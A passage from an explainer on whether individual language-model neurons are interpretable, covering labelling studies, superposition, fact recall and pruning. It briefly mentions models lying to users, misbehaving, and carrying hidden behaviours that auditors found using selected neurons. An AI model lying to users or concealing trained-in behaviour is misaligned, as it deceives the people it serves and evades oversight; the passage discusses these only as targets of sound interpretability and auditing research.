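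- An agent used the description to write new text. The text made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Random text makes the 95% easier to achieve. If a neuron responds to all the western US states but its description mentions only Colorado, a judge could still easily tell a passage about Colorado from one about cookery, and would never discover that the neuron also fires for Utah. Near-miss passages would better test whether a description is complete. The paper includes a Colorado neuron that occasionally responds to tornadoes too, and a description that omitted tornadoes would lose little accuracy on a test made up mostly of the neuron's usual contexts.

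The result most relevant to importance is that the model depends more on a neuron's stronger activations, which the researchers could also describe more precisely. So for a single neuron, the activations that matter and the ones people can interpret are largely the same. This result can be true alongside the DeepMind study's, which compared units rather than activations, because a neuron can have very clear strong activations even if removing it has little effect on the model.

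Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similar pattern without Goodfire's involvement. They measured how reliably a judge could tell the texts that activate one neuron from the texts that activate others. When the texts came from only the strongest activations, neurons in Gemma 3 4B did about as well as transcoder features. When the texts came from the whole range of activations, neurons did noticeably worse, and their weaker activations formed several distinct clusters of meaning.

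Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that neurons represent two-word phrases poorly. For each of 1,500 phrases, they looked for the neuron and the transcoder feature that best detected it. The best neurons separated texts with and without the phrase almost perfectly, scoring 0.988 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the text that activated each neuron most contained the phrase in close to 0% of cases, compared with 75.6% for transcoder features. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, the figure for neurons rose to 20.1%. A neuron can therefore detect a concept very well in a test but respond most strongly to something else, which is also a risk for the functional groups in Baan and colleagues' experiment.

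### What a neuron adds to the output

A neuron that responds to unrelated inputs may still have a single effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap, in work for Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes "John" both in prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automatically written description of the neuron's inputs had missed this shared effect.

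In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This figure addresses only half of the problem raised by the superposition hypothesis, because it measures what neurons output and not what activates them. A neuron's outgoing weights are fixed, so it adds the same combination of numbers every time, scaled up or down or reversed in sign. But unrelated inputs can activate the same neuron, so someone who wants to know why the "John" neuron fired still has to work out which of its triggers was present.

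Shone and Dunlap also examined how the model recalls facts. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so no small set held the fact alone. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, so in these cases people could interpret them even though storage was distributed.

### How many jobs does a neuron have?

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% estimate depends on what counts as one job. One of his examples is a neuron for the *Titanic* that activates more weakly on stories of other voyages and steam engines of the period, which could reasonably be called one job or three. His tool sometimes reported extra jobs because it looked only at the preceding text. It missed, for example, that a neuron was detecting that "boat" would come next. Based on strong activations in smaller samples that he examined more closely, he estimates that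 closer to 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. He warns against treating any of these figures as precise.

*NeuronScope* (2026) instead assumes that the texts that strongly activate a neuron have a mixture of several meanings, and uses AI agents to split a broad explanation into parts and group them. The number of meanings it finds will depend partly on how finely the agents divide them. Using a single broad label can hide real differences, since "nautical history" would combine all three topics the *Titanic* neuron responds to.

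Words with several meanings can also make a neuron look polysemantic when it is not. A neuron that fires on "bank" in texts about loans and in texts about rivers may be responding only to the word, even though the topics differ. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) finds that this effect distorts common measures of superposition in GPT-2 and larger models.

The choice of test texts matters too. Shone and Dunlap mention earlier work in which the explanation of a neuron changed with the dataset. inneratom-ai found that the router can make expert neurons look more selective than they are, and testingthewaters asked which texts Goodfire's results came from. testingthewaters also suggests testing system prompts and "glitch tokens", rare tokens that make models behave strangely, and proposes a sensible minimum standard, that we should learn more from an explanation of a model's behaviour than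 from reading the prompt.

For now, the 90% estimate rests on Goodfire's own audits. To check it independently, people or models outside Goodfire would need to label a random sample of neurons under rules fixed in advance. inneratom-ai announced a labelling study of the claim on 28 November 2026, but doesn't seem to have published results by early December. The work by Shabalin and Piotrowski and by Shone and Dunlap supports the general view that neurons are more readable than researchers had assumed, but neither tests the 90% figure.

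### From naming neurons to explaining behaviour

Even a correct label for every neuron would leave most of a model's behaviour unexplained. To explain why a model lied to a user or refused a request, researchers would have to show how thousands of labelled neurons interacted over many tokens, with attention moving information between those tokens. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of breaking models down into interpretable components and describing how they interact. The team now concentrates on research that can help with safety in the near term, such as finding out what a model was "thinking" when it misbehaved.

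Named neurons can be useful without a full explanation. In the post *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what makes them fire and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models given extra training. Neither use requires the selected neurons to be the ones the model needs most.

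### Readable neurons and pruning

A network can often do without a neuron that people can easily interpret. If many interpretable neurons help a model recall a fact, as Shone and Dunlap found, the model will usually still recall it after any one of them is removed. Keeping only the neurons with the clearest descriptions could therefore preserve several that do the same job and discard others whose job no other neuron does.

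However, selective neurons can matter a great deal for the specific thing they respond to. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* tested whether GPT-2 could tell apart the meanings of words such as "bank", and the model was right 73% of the time. Switching off neurons that distinguish between the meanings lowered its accuracy by 8 percentage points, while switching off neurons that don't lowered it by less than one. If guessing would score 50%, the larger drop is about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The DeepMind researchers measured loss on all images together, which would tend to hide such a specific effect. An interpretable neuron may therefore be worth keeping for one narrow purpose but not for general performance.

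Researchers may not be able to tell which single neurons are important for broad abilities. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) switched off neurons in a model with 250,880 of them and measured the loss on its written reasoning. The median effect of one neuron was 0.000024, well below the 0.0001 that rounding errors alone could produce. Rankings from two halves of the data had a correlation of only 0.059. The paper also tested 50 groups of 100 neurons. Removing a whole group at once raised the loss for 90% of the groups, although the effects of removing its neurons one at a time added up to a fall for every group. Measurement error may explain much of that disagreement, but it leaves no reliable ranking of importance to compare with how easily people can interpret each neuron.

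Models also need some activations that are hard to interpret. Shabalin and Piotrowski found clear meanings in Gemma 3 4B for neurons' strongest activations. But inneratom-ai found that models in the same family need at least a fifth of their neurons on every token to keep the loss nearly unchanged. Many of those neurons' activations must be weaker, and people can describe weaker activations less well.

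Pruning also does not necessarily make the remaining computation easier to follow. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) pruned an image transformer and compared it with an unpruned copy given the same kind of further training. The pruned model's weights split more cleanly into groups, but its circuits for recognising individual classes did not become more modular.

A direct test of whether the interpretable neurons are also the important ones could rank a language model's neurons by how well their descriptions predict their activity, keep only the top fraction, and compare the result with two versions that keep the same number of neurons, one chosen by importance score and the other at random. It would be most important to test each version before retraining, because retraining can change what the remaining neurons do, so that their old descriptions no longer fit.
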